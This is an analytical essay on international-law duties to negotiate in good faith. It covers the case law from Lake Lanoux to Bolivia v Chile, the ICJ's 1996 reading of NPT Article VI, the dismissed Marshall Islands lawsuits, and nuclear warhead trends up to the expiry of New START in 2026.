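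France had also turned down two other schemes that Spain was ready to accept. The arbitrators did not fault France for this. They held that a state must examine its neighbour's schemes but may prefer its own if it takes reasonable account of the neighbour's interests. They added that even if Spanish intransigence had ended the talks, France would have had to give Spain's interests a reasonable place in its final plan. That duty came from the 1866 agreement, and a promise only to negotiate might not create the same duty.

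### Whether the disputed activity must stop

A state that keeps building during the talks may leave nothing to negotiate about. A standstill, a duty not to change the situation while talks last, prevents this. But the arbitrators in *Lake Lanoux* found no general rule imposing one, and held that a state need not suspend its activities because of a dispute unless it has promised to do so.

France had made such a promise. In February 1949 the two countries set up a commission of engineers and agreed to leave things as they were until both governments decided otherwise. Read literally, this let Spain block the works for as long as it liked, but the Arbitral Tribunal treated the promise as a provisional measure that could last only while the commission showed some real activity. The engineers met in August 1949, did no useful work after that, and met again in 1955 to record that they could accomplish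 nothing. The standstill had lapsed by then at the latest. The arbitrators still considered it normal for states to agree to suspend the full exercise of their rights during talks, since this helps the negotiations.

When Uruguay approved two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, Argentina had a firmer text to rely on, the two countries' 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay. Under the treaty, a state that plans works must first inform a joint river commission, and must notify its neighbour if the works might cause significant damage. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either may go to court.

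Uruguay authorised two pulp mills before sending Argentina their environmental assessments. It gave the first an initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and began sending the assessment on 27 October. It authorised the second, Botnia's Orion mill, on 14 February 2005 and sent the file between August 2005 and January 2006. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the International Court of Justice (2010) held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify. The companies had told the commission about their plans, but the government itself had to provide the information. Uruguay also could not rely on having followed its own environmental legislation, because a state may not use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

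In May 2005 the two governments created a technical group to negotiate for 180 days, and during that period Uruguay allowed work on Orion's foundations. Uruguay acknowledged that international law requires a state to hold off on a project during negotiations, but argued that this did not cover preparatory work. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had a "no construction obligation" during the negotiation period and had breached it by approving the preparatory work.

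The obligation ended with the negotiations. According to Inter Press Service, the court held that Uruguay was free to build and operate the mill after the talks collapsed on 3 February 2006, because the 1975 treaty did not require Argentina's consent. The mill stayed even though Argentina had won on procedure.

*Lake Lanoux* and *Pulp Mills* are compatible if the standstill comes from the procedure in the treaty. The 1975 Statute set fixed periods for objection and negotiation, which would have been pointless if Uruguay could build during them. Uruguay's concession is only weak evidence of a wider rule, because it is one government's position in a lawsuit. If a treaty requires negotiation but sets no timetable, a court would probably hesitate to infer a standstill, because it could not tell from the text when the standstill ended.

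### Proving bad faith

The hardest part of enforcing a duty to negotiate may be proving that a state has broken it. Greece had this difficulty in its dispute with its northern neighbour over the name "Macedonia". In the Interim Accord of 1995, the two countries agreed to keep negotiating over the name under the UN Secretary-General. Greece also agreed not to object if its neighbour joined international organisations as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Macedonia sued after Greece nevertheless objected to its admission to NATO at the 2008 Bucharest summit.

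Greece argued in its defence that Macedonia had broken the accord first. Macedonia wanted the talks to produce a name for use only between the two countries, while it kept seeking recognition from everyone else under its constitutional name. Greece said this deprived the negotiations of their purpose.

In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the judges of the International Court of Justice held that the accord implied a duty to negotiate in good faith, although its text did not mention good faith. They cited the rule that states must perform every treaty in good faith, so a clause requiring "negotiations" probably demands much the same as one requiring "negotiations in good faith". The judges brought together the tests from the earlier cases, including those on railway traffic, Lake Lanoux and the North Sea. They took the standard of proof from a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru.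 To show bad faith, "something more must appear than the failure of particular negotiations". The evidence can be circumstantial, but it has to be "clear and convincing".

Greece did not meet that standard. Sixteen years without agreement did not prove a breach by either side. Political leaders in both countries had made inflexible public statements, which worried the court, but the UN mediator believed that the parties were negotiating in earnest. In March 2008 the mediator proposed the name "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)" for all purposes. Macedonia was willing to put the name to a referendum, but Greece rejected it. The court concluded that Macedonia had shown "a degree of openness".

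Greece also lost the main case, which concerned its objection to NATO membership. The International Court of Justice (2011) ruled that declaring Greece had violated the accord was sufficient redress.

The mediator's account helped Macedonia considerably. If two governments negotiate in private and nobody else keeps a record, each can offer only its own version, and an accuser will struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence. The accused state also has an advantage because the law does not presume bad faith, as the arbitrators said in *Lake Lanoux*. But the strict standard has some justification. The court noted that a finding of bad faith would entitle a party to claim release from its own obligations, and a state looking for a way out of a treaty could exploit a weaker test.

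It is still unclear whether a complaining state must prove bad faith, or only that its opponent never contemplated any change of position. In 1969 the court found that the North Sea talks had not been meaningful based only on the positions the parties had taken, without inquiring into bad faith. In 2011 it discussed meaningful talks and bad faith together. Proving that a state never contemplated any change would be easier than proving bad faith, at least against a government that kept repeating the same demand on the record.

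### When nobody has promised to negotiate

Good faith governs how a state conducts negotiations it has a duty to hold. That duty needs its own legal basis, and a history of talks may not provide one. Bolivia, which lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the International Court of Justice in 2013 to rule that Chile had to negotiate an agreement giving Bolivia sovereign access to the Pacific. The American Society of International Law counts eight legal grounds for the claim, including agreements between the two countries, Chilean declarations, and the expectations raised by years of discussions.

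The International Court of Justice (2018) said that states are generally free to start and end negotiations. If they agree to be bound to negotiate, however, they must enter into the talks and pursue them in good faith. According to the legal website Dipublico, the judges found by twelve votes to three that Chile had never undertaken to negotiate sovereign access to the Pacific Ocean for Bolivia. The court added that the two countries could still continue their dialogue.

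In 1927, Lithuania and Poland bound themselves to negotiate by accepting a League recommendation that specifically called for direct negotiations. Bolivia relied instead on a long series of exchanges in which, on the court's reading, Chile had shown a willingness to talk without committing itself. The policy behind the Bolivian result is sensible, even if the result looks severe by comparison, because governments would be more reluctant to start friendly discussions if each one risked creating a legal duty to continue.

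Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, can impose a duty where no treaty does. The most important recent example is the court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which found a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment, according to *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026). This duty requires "sustained and continuous forms of co-operation". Treaties are a principal way to fulfil it, but states can also cooperate by other means.

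Some parts of the opinion apply more widely beyond the environment than others. The court repeated an earlier statement that good faith is a basic principle for creating and performing legal obligations "whatever their source". That principle applies to treaties on any subject, but it concerns how states carry out obligations they already have, so Bolivia could not have won by invoking good faith alone.

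The duty to cooperate is a more promising basis for new obligations. The court traced it to the UN Charter, whose first article lists cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems among the organisation's purposes. A lawyer could argue from this for similar duties in other fields. Yet the customary duty the court identified concerns the environment, and a duty to cooperate is looser than a duty to negotiate a particular treaty. Burroughs, who works for the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, sees the same need for cooperation behind the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, though he acknowledges that the judges did not expressly mention a duty to cooperate. For problems outside the environment, such as the risks of frontier AI, a written promise is still a much safer basis for a duty than an argument from the climate opinion.

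### A checklist for negotiating states

The cases support the following list, in which "settled" means that a rule applies to any duty to negotiate unless the parties agree otherwise.

A state with a duty to negotiate must:

1. Enter into talks on the agreed subject. (Settled, but the treaty determines the subject and any starting date.)
2. Pursue the talks as far as possible, with the aim of reaching agreement. (Settled.)
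3. Be prepared to consider changing its position. (Settled.)
4. Examine the other side's proposals and pay reasonable regard to its interests. (Settled.)
5. Give notice and share information before it decides on a project. (Depends on the treaty.)

It must not:

6. Break off the talks or interrupt communications without justification. (Settled.)
7. Cause abnormal or unjustified delays. (Settled, but hard to apply without a timetable.)
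8. Disregard the procedures that the parties have agreed. (Settled.)
9. Use the talks as a formality before doing what it had already decided to do. (Settled.)
10. Authorise or begin the disputed activity during the talks. (Depends on the treaty.)

It may still:

11. Bargain hard and prefer its own plan. (Settled.)
12. Refuse a particular proposal. (Settled.)
13. End up without an agreement, even after many years. (Settled, unless the treaty requires a result.)
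14. Go ahead with the disputed activity once serious talks have failed. (Depends on the treaty.)

Much of what a complaining state would most want therefore depends on what the drafters write. The next table shows what the law provides if they write only that the parties shall negotiate, and what they could add.

| Question | If the treaty says only "negotiate" | What drafters could add |
|---|---|---|
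| Must the parties reach agreement? | No | A duty to conclude an agreement, as in Article III of the NPT |
| When must talks start and finish? | No fixed dates; a state must avoid abnormal delay | Deadlines, such as the 180-day periods in the River Uruguay treaty |
| Must the disputed activity stop during the talks? | Probably not | A standstill with a clear beginning and end |
| Can a state go ahead if the talks fail? | Yes, within its other legal obligations | A requirement of consent, or a ruling by a third party |
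| Who can show what happened in the talks? | Usually only the parties | A mediator or an agreed record |

Even careful drafting would leave some cases unclear between hard bargaining and refusing to negotiate. Denmark and the Netherlands offered no alternative to equidistance, and their talks with West Germany did not meet the good-faith standard. France made one concession after another and easily met it. Macedonia conceded less but also met it, mainly because it was willing to hold a referendum on a name it had not chosen. None of these rulings establishes how much a state has to move, or whether concessions on minor points are enough when it refuses to discuss the main one. A government with good lawyers could probably do just enough to comply for years by answering every proposal and making small changes to its own.

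## What did the International Court of Justice decide in 1996, and can a court enforce the promise?

In 1996 the International Court of Justice read Article VI as requiring states to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion. Nobody had asked the judges about Article VI, and their advisory opinion bound no state. Lawyers still disagree about whether the court's reading was right. When the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the obligation in 2014, the courts dismissed its cases without deciding whether any nuclear power had broken it.

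### The question about nuclear weapons

Certain UN bodies may ask the court for an advisory opinion, an answer to a legal question that, unlike a judgment, does not bind states. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war. The court refused the request because the question was outside the organisation's scope. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked more broadly whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

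Disarmament was part of the reason the General Assembly asked the question, although the question did not mention Article VI. In the preamble to its request, the Assembly noted complaints at the NPT's fourth review conference about slow progress, and called the complete elimination of nuclear weapons the only guarantee against nuclear war. Twenty-eight governments sent written statements. At the hearings in late 1995, the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke for Japan, and a council member from Rongelap Atoll spoke for the Marshall Islands.

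The fourteen judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with the UN Charter's rules on force and with the law of armed conflict. They found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban on the weapons as such. They then split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote carried the conclusion that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that the court could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

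### How the judges reached Article VI

That gap led the judges to discuss disarmament. In paragraph 98, they warned that continuing disagreement over the legal status of nuclear weapons would damage international law and the stability of the international order. They thought the best way to end the disagreement was the "long-promised complete nuclear disarmament". If no state had nuclear weapons, the question they had left unanswered would hardly matter.

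In paragraph 99, the Court quoted Article VI and held that its obligation goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct". States must "achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. In paragraph 100, the Court described this as a twofold obligation to pursue negotiations and to conclude them, which formally concerned the 182 states then party to the NPT.

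The next three paragraphs collect support for the obligation:

- In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons.
- In 1954 it unanimously called for work on a convention that would prohibit them.
- The UN Charter and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties both require states to carry out their obligations in good faith.
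- In April 1995 the Security Council urged "all States", and not only the NPT's parties, to pursue the negotiations described in Article VI.
- The conference that extended the NPT in May 1995 reaffirmed the importance of fulfilling Article VI.

The judges then voted unanimously for the opinion's last conclusion, known as 2F. The American, Russian, British, French and Chinese judges all supported it. So did Shigeru Oda of Japan, who had cast the only vote against answering the request.

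| | Article VI (1968) | Conclusion 2F (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" | Nobody named: "There exists an obligation" |
| What the duty is | To "pursue negotiations in good faith" | To "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations" |
| Nuclear disarmament | "Effective measures" relating to it | Negotiations leading to it "in all its aspects" |
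| End of the arms race | "At an early date" | Not mentioned |
| What "strict and effective international control" applies to | General and complete disarmament | Nuclear disarmament |
| Deadline for nuclear disarmament | None | None |

Article VI contains nothing like the words "bring to a conclusion". In paragraphs 98 to 103 of the opinion, the judges did not explain how a promise to pursue negotiations became a promise to finish them. They did not compare "pursue" with the verbs in the treaty's other articles or discuss the Geneva talks that produced the text.

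The required result in paragraph 99 of the Court's opinion is disarmament itself, whereas conclusion 2F requires states to conclude negotiations that lead to it. If the nuclear powers signed a treaty to dismantle their arsenals over thirty years, they would arguably satisfy conclusion 2F when they signed, but they would not achieve the result in paragraph 99 until they had dismantled the last warhead.

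### The passage's legal weight

In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, criticized the court's reading. He pointed out that advisory opinions do not bind states and that nobody had asked the court what Article VI means. He therefore called the passage a "dictum", a remark on a matter outside the case, and credited the description to Stephen Schwebel, the court's American vice-president. Ford also suggested that the judges had exceeded their powers, because the court's Statute requires a request for an advisory opinion to state the question exactly.

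He is right that the opinion is not binding and that the passage went beyond the question. The suggestion that the court exceeded its powers is weaker. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996), the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, had already answered a similar complaint, arguing that disarmament was too closely linked to the legality of the weapons to leave out, and that the rule against deciding more than the parties request does not apply in advisory proceedings. Schwebel himself voted for conclusion 2F. The General Assembly, which had asked the question, did not object to the extra answer. In December 1996 it adopted a resolution, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (1996), that underlined the conclusion and called for talks in 1997 on a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 22, with 32 abstentions.

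Calling the passage a dictum also matters less at the International Court of Justice than it would in an English or American court. Even the Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case, so its statements about a treaty influence other states mainly by persuading them. The judges' unanimity makes conclusion 2F more persuasive, but their failure to explain it makes it less so.

### "Pursue" and "conclude"

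Ford's best argument is that the drafters stated firm duties clearly elsewhere in the treaty, so if they had meant "conclude" in Article VI, they would probably have written it. Article III supports him, because it requires states to conclude inspection agreements.

The drafting record supports this reading. Castañeda had asked only for a promise to try to reach agreements, and the superpowers then weakened his wording. Ford also quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith's statement that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

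Defenders of the court rely more on the treaty's purpose. Burroughs considers the finding reasonable because the NPT clearly makes eliminating nuclear weapons an objective and provides a route to it: stop their spread, end the arms race, then negotiate disarmament. Joyner's view that disarmament is one of the treaty's three equal purposes gives this argument some support. But parties can promise to work towards a treaty's purpose without promising to achieve it. Burroughs himself thinks the need to prevent nuclear catastrophe influenced the judges' finding. Ford has the better case on the text and the drafting record.

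Ford takes his argument too far, however, when he concludes that states need only pursue negotiations, not "engage in" them. Under the case law on good faith, a state with a willing partner could not refuse to negotiate, though Ford is right that a state cannot negotiate if every possible partner refuses. He accepts elsewhere that a party must actually seek negotiations to some degree.

Ford acknowledges that his reading also has an awkward consequence. A state that sought talks in good faith while its arms race escalated would comply with Article VI, but one that ended the race without negotiating technically might not. He answers that once an arms race has ended, there is nothing left to negotiate about.

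### Can one state breach a duty to reach agreement?

Ford calls the twofold obligation incoherent as a test of any one state's conduct, because an agreement needs at least two willing parties. If Britain made reasonable proposals and Russia rejected them all, it would be strange to find Britain in breach because no treaty resulted. The judges also cannot have meant that a state must accept every proposal it receives, or disarm while its rivals do not.

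A narrower reading of paragraph 99 largely avoids this problem. The judges said that states must achieve disarmament by a particular course of conduct, the pursuit of negotiations in good faith. Perhaps the goal of disarmament determines what the talks must aim at and how long the duty lasts. A state would not breach the duty simply because a round of talks failed, but it would have to keep trying. A treaty that only capped the number of warheads would not fulfil the duty. This reading makes conclusion 2F workable, but also much closer to an ordinary duty to negotiate. The judges did not spell it out.

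### Must general disarmament come first?

Nuclear disarmament could be delayed indefinitely if it had to wait for the treaty on general and complete disarmament that Article VI also mentions. Ford finds some support for putting that treaty first in the preamble, which refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a general disarmament treaty. He also infers from the preamble that international tension has to ease before disarmament, and that states without nuclear weapons share responsibility for easing it.

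The court treated nuclear disarmament as a separate objective, which fits the text better than treating it as part of general disarmament. Article VI lists measures on nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general disarmament as different subjects for negotiation. Myrdal had the word "nuclear" added to the first, which would have had little point if the general treaty already covered it. Burroughs notes that the judges also pointed to a pattern of banning weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, such as those on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, which states concluded without waiting for general disarmament.

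Governments still argue about whether nuclear disarmament is conditional on general disarmament. At the 2026 review conference, according to Burroughs, Russia came close to saying that it is when it called for the two to be "seamlessly integrated".

### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The duty in Article VI could bind them only if it also existed in customary law.

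Bedjaoui wrote that every state has a twofold duty to negotiate in good faith and to achieve the desired result, and that after fifty years of "at least formal unanimity" this duty had probably become customary international law. The court did not expressly say so, but Burroughs thinks that a close reading of its reasoning "virtually compels" the conclusion. He relies on the General Assembly's unanimous resolutions, and adds one from 1978 that gave nuclear weapons first priority in disarmament talks.

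Later votes give some support to this view. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from a disarmament campaign group, calls conclusion 2F the authoritative interpretation of Article VI. It reports that in 2002 the General Assembly voted 161 to four, with one abstention, in favour of the paragraph containing the conclusion. Some of the 22 states that opposed the whole resolution in 1996 may therefore have objected mainly to other parts of it, such as the call for immediate talks.

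A rule normally becomes customary international law only if states act on it as well as vote for it, and nine states still keep nuclear weapons. The votes are fairly good evidence that most governments accept a duty to negotiate, but weaker evidence of a customary duty to achieve disarmament, because the states that would have to disarm have not behaved as if they had that duty.

The nuclear-weapon states generally accept that Article VI binds them but deny breaching it. In 2006 and 2010 British ministers told Parliament that renewing the country's nuclear deterrent was consistent with the NPT. The United States has acknowledged in its own courts that the treaty is legally binding and that a breach may lead to international remedies. The Marshall Islands sought such remedies.

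### The Marshall Islands sue nine states

The Marshall Islands is a chain of Pacific atolls that the United States administered for the United Nations after the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there. The country became a UN member in 1991 and joined the NPT in 1995. On 24 April 2014 its government filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine states it believed had nuclear weapons.

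The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) sets out the Marshall Islands' claims against the United Kingdom under Article VI and customary law. The Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had failed to pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion, was improving its nuclear weapons and planned to keep them indefinitely, and had obstructed other states' efforts to start negotiations. It asked the court to declare Britain in breach and order it to take all steps needed to comply within one year, including starting negotiations on a disarmament convention if nobody else did. The application used the wording of conclusion 2F, so a ruling on it would probably have shown whether the 1996 reading was binding law.

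Most of the applications failed immediately because the court can hear a case against a state only with that state's consent. Some states consent in advance by declaring that they accept the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with other states that have done the same, subject to any exceptions they attach. The Marshall Islands made its declaration in 2013. Of the nine states it sued, only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had made one. It invited the other six to accept jurisdiction for this case, and none did.

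| State | Party to the NPT | Had accepted jurisdiction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Objection upheld 8–8, on the president's casting vote |
| India | No | Yes | Dismissed 9–7 |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | Dismissed 9–7 |
| China, France, Russia, United States | Yes | No | Not entered on the court's list |
| Israel | No | No | Not entered on the court's list |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | No | Not entered on the court's list |

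The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, therefore never had to answer the claim in The Hague.

### The awareness test

Britain raised five objections to the case. The first was that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. Two others were that exceptions in the two countries' declarations excluded the claim. The remaining two were that the court could not decide the claim without the other nuclear powers, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The International Court of Justice dealt only with the first objection.

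A dispute exists when two states "hold clearly opposite views" about an international obligation. In October 2016 the court held that the evidence must also show that, before the case was filed, the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" of the other state's opposition. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a government would have no chance to respond to a complaint before being sued. The complaining state does not have to protest formally or give notice that it intends to sue.

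The Marshall Islands had never raised the matter directly with Britain, although senior British officials had visited the islands. Its case relied mainly on two speeches. In one, in September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The court read this as encouragement, not as an accusation that anyone had broken the law.

The second speech, given in February 2014 at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, was much more direct, accusing states with nuclear arsenals of "failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. The court still found it insufficient because Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the speech did not specify what Britain had done wrong.

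The Marshall Islands also cited votes at the United Nations. In December 2013 it had supported a resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and Britain had voted against. The judges replied that a vote on a resolution containing many proposals does not show what a state thinks of each one. The same caution applies to Bedjaoui's argument that General Assembly resolutions helped turn Article VI into customary international law.

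Eight judges voted to uphold Britain's objection and eight voted to reject it, so President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote to uphold it. The six judges from states with nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States) all voted to uphold it. Judges do not represent their governments, and the Japanese and Italian judges voted the same way, but the split did not help the court look impartial. Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States".

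The court issued its judgments on India and Pakistan the same day, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports. Those two cases would have tested Bedjaoui's theory of custom, because neither state belongs to the NPT.

### The dissenting judges

The Australian judge James Crawford made the most detailed criticism in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*. He wrote that neither the court nor its predecessor had previously rejected an entire case because no dispute existed when the applicant filed it. On three earlier occasions, judges had refused part of a claim for that reason. Each time, the two governments had already discussed a related matter without mentioning the part that was refused, which suggested that they did not disagree about it.

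Crawford found no basis for the awareness requirement in the court's earlier decisions. The majority relied heavily on a judgment in a case between Nicaragua and Colombia, delivered on 17 March 2016, the day after the hearings in the British case ended. Crawford argued that the court had observed in that judgment, as a matter of fact, that Colombia knew of Nicaragua's opposition, but had not said that a dispute legally required such knowledge.

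He also objected that the ruling was needlessly formal. In earlier cases, the court had excused a condition that was unmet when the case was filed if it was met later and the applicant could simply file again. In 2008, for example, the court allowed Croatia's case against Serbia to proceed although Serbia had not been a UN member when Croatia applied. By the time of the 2016 judgment, Britain plainly knew what the Marshall Islands alleged and disagreed with it.

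Patrick Robinson, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson*, thought the awareness test was wrong but that the Marshall Islands had met it anyway. Peter Tomka (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Tomka*, agreed that a dispute existed but thought the claim inadmissible, because disarmament requires the co-operation of all states, especially the nuclear ones. He therefore voted against Britain's objection but also against hearing the case, which is why the second vote in the British case was nine to seven.

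Tomka's point is close to Britain's objection about absent states. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, the court will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the legal position of a state that is not taking part. The question here was whether the judges could assess Britain's good faith without also assessing how Russia or the United States had behaved. Dalveer Bhandari voted with the majority, but *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* says the court should have decided this objection and the remaining ones. Crawford would have left this objection until the court heard the substance of the case.

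The majority's concern was reasonable, because a letter to London would have taken the Marshall Islands little effort and given Britain a chance to reply. But the court could have applied its rule only to future cases and let this one continue. In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accepted jurisdiction and took part. After that, the Marshall Islands could no longer correct its mistake by writing a letter and suing again.

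### The lawsuit in the United States

Because the United States had not accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, the Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California in April 2014. The Marshall Islands asked for a declaration that the United States was breaching Article VI and an order requiring it to call negotiations within a year. The district court dismissed the case in 2015. It held that it could not bind the other parties to the treaty and that an order to only one state would not repair the alleged injury.

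A federal appeals court agreed with that outcome on 31 July 2017. Judge Margaret McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, gave three overlapping reasons:

- Article VI is not "self-executing", which means that American courts cannot enforce it directly. It calls for future action by the president and the Senate, and terms such as "effective measures" give judges no standard to apply.
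- Since the courts could not enforce the article, they could not remedy the injury.
- The US Constitution leaves decisions about when, where and whether to negotiate with other countries to the elected branches of government. An order to negotiate in good faith would make judges a "nanny to the executive".

McKeown also quoted the 1969 Senate debate, in which William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, assured a colleague that "nobody is going to be able to enforce the treaty against us". McKeown noted that Fulbright was legally wrong, because the US Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land. But she took his remark as evidence that senators had not expected courts to enforce the NPT.

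McKeown's ruling concerned American courts and did not decide whether the United States had kept its promise. She compared "undertakes to pursue" in Article VI with "undertakes to comply" in the UN Charter's article on the International Court of Justice's decisions. The US Supreme Court had already held that American judges cannot directly enforce the promise to comply either, so a victory in The Hague would still be difficult to enforce in the United States.

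### What a successful case would need

A future claimant would first need the other state's consent to jurisdiction. Declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction are unreliable because a government can change them when it expects a lawsuit, as Britain's amendment shows. A clause in the treaty itself, which the NPT lacks, would be more secure. The UN convention on racial discrimination, which Crawford discusses, lets any party take an unresolved dispute to the court after trying negotiation or the convention's own procedures, unless the parties agree on another method.

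Proving a dispute should now be easier, because governments know what the court expects. The claimant can write to the other state, identify the conduct it objects to, explain which obligation that conduct breaches, and allow time for a reply. Public statements might also be enough if they are specific and the accused government is present. *Are We Fighting Yet?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may have met the new test by linking that treaty to Article VI at a UN meeting that nuclear-armed states attended. The paper also warns that repeating such accusations at NPT conferences could paralyse disarmament talks.

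A claimant that won would still face limits on what judges could order. They could declare a breach, as the court did in Macedonia's favour in 2011, and order a government to enter talks, make proposals or answer other states' proposals. They could not order an absent state to attend, or require any state to accept a particular treaty. The Marshall Islands also complained that Britain was modernising its weapons, but judges could order Britain to stop only if they read Article VI as requiring a standstill, which it does not mention.

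If a state ignored the judgment, the winning state could ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. But the Council's five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states, and each can veto enforcement measures.

The General Assembly could avoid the problems of consent and proof by requesting another advisory opinion, this time with a direct question about Article VI. No nuclear-armed state could block the request alone, since the General Assembly has no veto, and the judges would not need to find a dispute between particular governments. They could explain what "bring to a conclusion" requires of a state whose rivals refuse to negotiate. Ford could no longer object that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI, but the opinion would still not be binding.

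## Did Article VI bring disarmament, and why do states without nuclear weapons feel cheated?

The world has less than a third as many nuclear warheads as in 1968, but Article VI probably had little to do with the reduction. Stockpiles almost doubled during the treaty's first two decades and shrank only as the Cold War ended. States without nuclear weapons feel cheated mainly because they immediately and permanently renounced them, while the nuclear powers repeatedly agreed to lists of disarmament steps and left many of them undone.

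### The number of warheads

In 1968 the world had roughly 39,000 nuclear warheads, about three quarters of them American, according to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2010). *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187. Most governments keep their numbers secret, so all of these figures are uncertain, and the older estimates may count retired warheads differently.

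The 2026 total includes about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, nearly all of them American or Russian. The other 9,745 are available for military use. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that this number grew by about 130 during 2025, although part of the change comes from new information about Russia's forces. It was the ninth annual increase in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The overall total still falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber dismantled ones.

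### What caused the cuts

The two largest nuclear powers negotiated their main limits with each other, outside the NPT.

| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Capped American and Soviet missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
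| START I, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers but not the warheads on them. The United States and the Soviet Union kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their stockpiles could grow within the agreement. The totals came down after 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to reduce the Soviet Union's military burden, and fell fastest after the country broke up. Kristensen and colleagues observe that officials often credit recent arms control agreements with the reduction, though most of it happened in the 1990s.

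Some of the largest cuts were made without negotiation, so a duty to negotiate cannot easily explain them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) recounts that France reduced its arsenal from more than 540 warheads to about 290 without a treaty. France also scrapped its land-based missiles and closed the plants that made its fissile material.

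Article VI had some influence. President Lyndon Johnson used the signing ceremony on 1 July 1968 to announce that the superpowers would hold talks on limiting strategic weapons, and the preambles of both SALT I and New START mention the article. But the two governments also had other reasons to talk, including the cost of the competition and the fear of a surprise attack, and the arsenals kept growing for years after Article VI took effect.

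The nuclear test ban is probably the best evidence of Article VI's influence. In 1995, when the parties to the NPT were deciding how long to extend it, they agreed that a comprehensive test ban treaty should be completed no later than 1996. It opened for signature in September 1996 but has never come into force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, explosive nuclear testing almost ceased. The parties also called in 1995 for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but they set no date for finishing it, and states have still not seriously negotiated one. The deadline was probably not the only difference between the two cases, since talks on the test ban were already under way in 1995.

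### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American and Russian strategic weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) explains. Russia had stopped exchanging data under the treaty in 2023, in protest at American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but let the treaty expire without accepting the offer.

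The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces without building new warheads, because both have spare ones in storage and room for them on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, and realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both governments loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

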